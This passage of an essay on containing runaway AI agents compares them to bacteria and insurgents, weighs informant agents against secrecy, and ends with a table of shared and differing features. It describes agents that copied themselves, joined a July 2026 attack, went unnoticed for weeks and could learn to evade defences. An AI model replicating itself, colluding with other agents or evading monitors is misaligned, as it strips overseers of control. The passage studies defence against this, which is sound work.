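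Bacteria do not think ahead, so Chassang compares agents that do to insurgents, who are few and survive by hiding among a larger population. Counterinsurgency researchers stress that civilians know things the government doesn't, and share more of what they know when the government gives them security and services. Chassang infers that developers should train ordinary agents to recognise misbehaviour in others, keep the evidence and report it. Some agents refused to join the July attack, and by this standard they should also have alerted OpenAI's staff.

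The comparisons with bacteria and insurgents conflict in several places. A dose strong enough to kill all the bacteria leaves none to become resistant, so the bacterial comparison favours striking early and at full strength. Insurgents can learn from a raid on someone else, so even a defence that works reveals information if other agents can see it, which is a reason for secrecy. Yet a network of informants needs thousands of agents that know what to look for, and a rogue agent could learn the same list. The reserve principle of keeping the best models away from other agents also conflicts with the informant principle of placing watchers everywhere. A report that describes an attack in useful detail could itself help other agents resist defences if they read it, much as a plasmid spreads resistance among bacteria.

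Some of this could be fixed by sending reports to people through a channel that other agents cannot read, and by having weaker models do the watching while the reserve checks what they find. The choice between secrecy and a wide network of informants is harder, and probably depends on how far ahead the agents can plan. For agents like those of July 2026, which mostly took up ideas they found in shared text, cleaning up the text seems more urgent than secrecy. Unlike the bacterial comparison, the insurgent one also accounts for people who may side with the threat. Someone who profits from a runaway copy has little reason to report it, and might need compensation, as a farmer with a sick herd does.

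In the table below, "not yet known" marks features for which the evidence on AI comes only from tests, models or isolated cases.

| Feature | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by reproducing | Not yet known | Copying works in tests; nobody has measured an R above 1 outside them |
| Costs more to stop later | Shared | More copies mean more machines to search and more owners to persuade |
| People notice it late | Shared | OpenAI took about eight weeks to understand what its agents were doing |
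| Silence and slow institutions | Shared | The same kinds of people, with similar reasons |
| Plans around its opponents | Different | Germs and pests adapt only by selection |
| Wins people's help | Not yet known | A few reported cases, none of which sustained a spread |
| Delay before a new case can spread | Different | No incubation, only transfer and set-up |
| Cases learn from each other's failures | Different | Agents pass on whole plans, errors included |
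| One weakness runs through the population | Shared | Copies of a model are as alike as plants of one variety |
| Limited habitat | Shared | Large models need scarce chips, though the range is widening |
| Lies dormant | Shared | Stored weights last like seeds in soil |
| Attempts at control favour evasion | Not yet known | Seen with antibiotics and in models, not clearly in deployed AI |
| Makers hold records and an exact copy | Different | No pathogen comes with logs |
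| Defenders can use the same kind of system | Not yet known | Nobody has set AI against a runaway AI |
| People can decline to create it | Different | Mirror bacteria are the rare biological parallel |
| Hosts want to keep it | Shared | True of garden plants and cats, though not of viruses |
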